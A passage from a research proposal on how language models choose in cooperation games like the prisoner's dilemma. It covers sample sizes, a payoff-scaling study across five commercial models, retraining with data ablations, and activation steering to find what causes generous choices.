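Doubling the number of families lowers the detectable difference from 23 points to 16, while collecting five times as many answers barely lowers it. Seven families, as many as Liu and colleagues assembled, would be enough to detect large effects such as those in the invented example. Detecting effects of about 10 points would require more than 20 families, each with its base model and intermediate versions available.

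Some effects may vary more than this. When Ye and colleagues changed the prompt format, cooperation shifted by between 1 and 77 points in four models, with a standard deviation of about 36 points. With that much variation, an experiment on seven families could reliably detect an average effect only if it were about 46 points or larger. Effects on single decisions should vary less, because Ye and colleagues' models played repeated games against copies of themselves, which can magnify small differences.

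A reasonable first experiment would use seven families and 24 games, half with well-known payoffs and half with new ones. Crossing the labels, defaults, questions and recipients gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 versions of each game. With four answers per version, each model would give 5,184 answers, and the 21 models (seven families at three stages) would give 108,864. The four answers should come from four differently worded prompts, two with each option order, because Ye and colleagues warn that comparing only two wordings is weak evidence. Familiar and new payoffs appear in different games, so comparing them will be less precise than the other comparisons. Refusals and unusable answers should count as a separate outcome.

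### A large factorial study of payoff size

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran a larger experiment of this type for less than 160 dollars. They crossed five commercial models with ten payoff sizes, five languages and four pairings of cooperative and selfish personas, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 ten-round games and 200,000 decisions.

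The game was a prisoner's dilemma about a criminal interrogation, in which each player had to minimize a penalty of 0, 2, 6 or 10. Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the units but not which option is better or by what proportion, so a player who considers only the penalties should choose the same way every time.

All five models changed their behavior. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten sizes. It also shows the persona effect, which is the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one.

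| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 points | −30 points |

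The models often changed in opposite directions, so the average for all five varied by only 15 points. Differences between models accounted for 45 percent of the variation in average cooperation. The effect of payoff size common to all models accounted for 6 percent, and differences in how the models responded to payoff size accounted for another 18 percent. Without Grok, the common effect fell to 1 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The proposed experiment should therefore fit each model family separately.

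Random mistakes do not easily explain the changes. If a player makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, larger penalties should lead to more defection, at least in a single round. But GPT and Grok cooperated more at most of the larger penalty sizes than at the smallest. Most models already showed the effect in the first round, so it did not come only from reactions to earlier moves.

The proposed experiment should use payoffs of similar size in all its games. Otherwise, models may treat new payoffs differently because the numbers are larger or smaller, which could be mistaken for an effect of recall. *Same Game, Different Story* suggests rescaling each game's payoffs to the same range in the regression, but the models would still read the original numbers.

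The persona results also complicate an otherwise direct test of the standpoint explanation. Qwen3 cooperated in 80 percent of its choices when the prompt called it selfish and in 7 percent when the prompt called it cooperative. Han and colleagues suggest that the story is ambiguous because a cooperative suspect might help either a partner in crime or the police. All five models also cooperated more when given the selfish persona if no penalty was above 1, and the study cannot explain why. Researchers should therefore check that a selfish persona has the intended meaning in a neutral story before adding it to the main experiment.

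Cooperation was always Option B in this study, and Han and colleagues do not report swapping the letters. A preference for one letter could have raised or lowered the overall cooperation rates, although it would not explain why the rates changed with payoff size. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told models to maximize a reward, so differences between languages may come from this mistake.

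Han and colleagues propose several possible causes, including how models process small numbers, differences in post-training, and parts of the prompt that stay the same when the payoffs change. In a small check with Gemini, an extra decimal place changed cooperation by about 1 point, while a tenfold change in payoff size changed it by about 10, so the number of decimal places alone is unlikely to explain the main result. They recommend comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of one open-weight model to isolate the effect of post-training.

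### Retraining with some texts left out

Comparing existing versions of a model shows when its behavior changed, but not which training examples changed it. To find out, researchers would have to retrain copies of one base model. OLMo 3 would be suitable because its developer also publishes the training data.

One copy of the model would go through the usual post-training. A second would be trained without the examples that teach service to a user, a third without refusals and other examples of avoiding harm, and a fourth without either. Neutral text should replace the missing examples so that all four copies get the same amount of training. Kumar and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds, and doing the same here would take 12 training runs.

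If helpfulness training causes the giving, copies without it should respond less to the other player's gain. If refusal training causes it, copies trained without refusals should differ less in how they respond to approving and reversed labels. If all four copies give equally often and respond to the other player's gain in the same way, the behavior probably came from pretraining or from the examples all four share.

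The two kinds of examples overlap. A polite answer to a user's request teaches both service and tact, so researchers would have to rewrite some examples instead of deleting them. Almost all assistant training also rewards doing what the user asks, and a model that never learned to do this might not follow a game's rules well enough to be tested.

Testing recall requires filtering the pretraining data, because a base model has already read about famous games before post-training begins. Researchers could pretrain a small model from scratch without textbooks, experimental reports and popular accounts of these games. If recall is responsible, that model should treat well-known and new payoffs alike, while a model trained on unfiltered data should not. The filter would miss some texts, and a small model might not remember the games well even without filtering.

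A cheaper test would add information instead of removing it. Researchers could invent a game and write two sets of articles about it, one saying that experts recommend the generous option and the other saying that they recommend the selfish one. They would then train half the copies of a model on each set. If the copies still choose the recommended option after the payoffs change, recall can produce both generous and selfish play. This result would not show that recall explains how existing models play the prisoner's dilemma.

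Retraining gives stronger evidence about cause than comparing released models, but only for one base model. The comparison across many model families would still be needed to find out whether the same cause is common.

### Internal interventions that transfer

Identical choices can have different internal causes. Ferraz and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, which chose almost identically in their games. In both versions, a simple classifier could identify the option with the better payoff from the model's internal activity. But after accounting for the actual payoffs, a stronger internal signal predicted the choice only in the instruction-tuned version, by about 5 percentage points per standard deviation. The regression proposed here could produce the same coefficients for both versions and so fail to detect this difference.

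To look for a general cause of giving, researchers could find an internal direction that separates prosocial from selfish choices when the labels are "Cooperate" and "Defect", then steer the model along it with the original, neutral and reversed labels. If the direction represents benefits to others, steering should increase giving under all three sets of labels. If it represents the word "Cooperate", steering should increase giving under the original labels, reduce it under the reversed ones and have little effect under the neutral ones. Steering along a direction that represents benefits to others should also increase giving with new payoffs, and have little effect on decisions that affect nobody else.

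A direction can also contain a preference for an answer letter. Ferraz and colleagues removed that part before testing whether the payoff signal affected choices. The usual way to do this is to subtract the overlap:

d⊥ = d − (d · m)m

where d is the original direction, m is a direction of length 1 that represents the answer letter, and d · m measures their overlap. Researchers could remove the directions for the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the same way. If steering then stopped working, the original effect probably depended on those words.

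Failure to transfer would not rule out a general cause, since the method might have found the wrong direction. If the direction did transfer, that would show only that it can produce giving, as with Zhang and colleagues' steering vector, so researchers would also need to test what the model does without it.

### Models without a public base version

For most commercial assistants, outside researchers cannot access the base version or the model's internal activity. They can still vary the labels, defaults, payoffs, questions and recipients, which could identify what triggers a model's generosity but not which stage of training created the response. A commercial model might respond to these factors the same way an open-weight model does and still have acquired its behavior differently, just as the two versions of Qwen2.5 made similar choices through different internal processes.

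Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which is how Lu and colleagues made GPT-4o more self-interested. Fine-tuning can show how easily a behavior changes, but it cannot remove earlier training. Closed models can also change or disappear during a long study. Han and colleagues moved a sixth model to their supplement because its name had no date and its developer had marked it as a preview, so others might not be able to test the same version later. Developers could run the full experiment on their own base and intermediate models and publish the coefficients without releasing the models.
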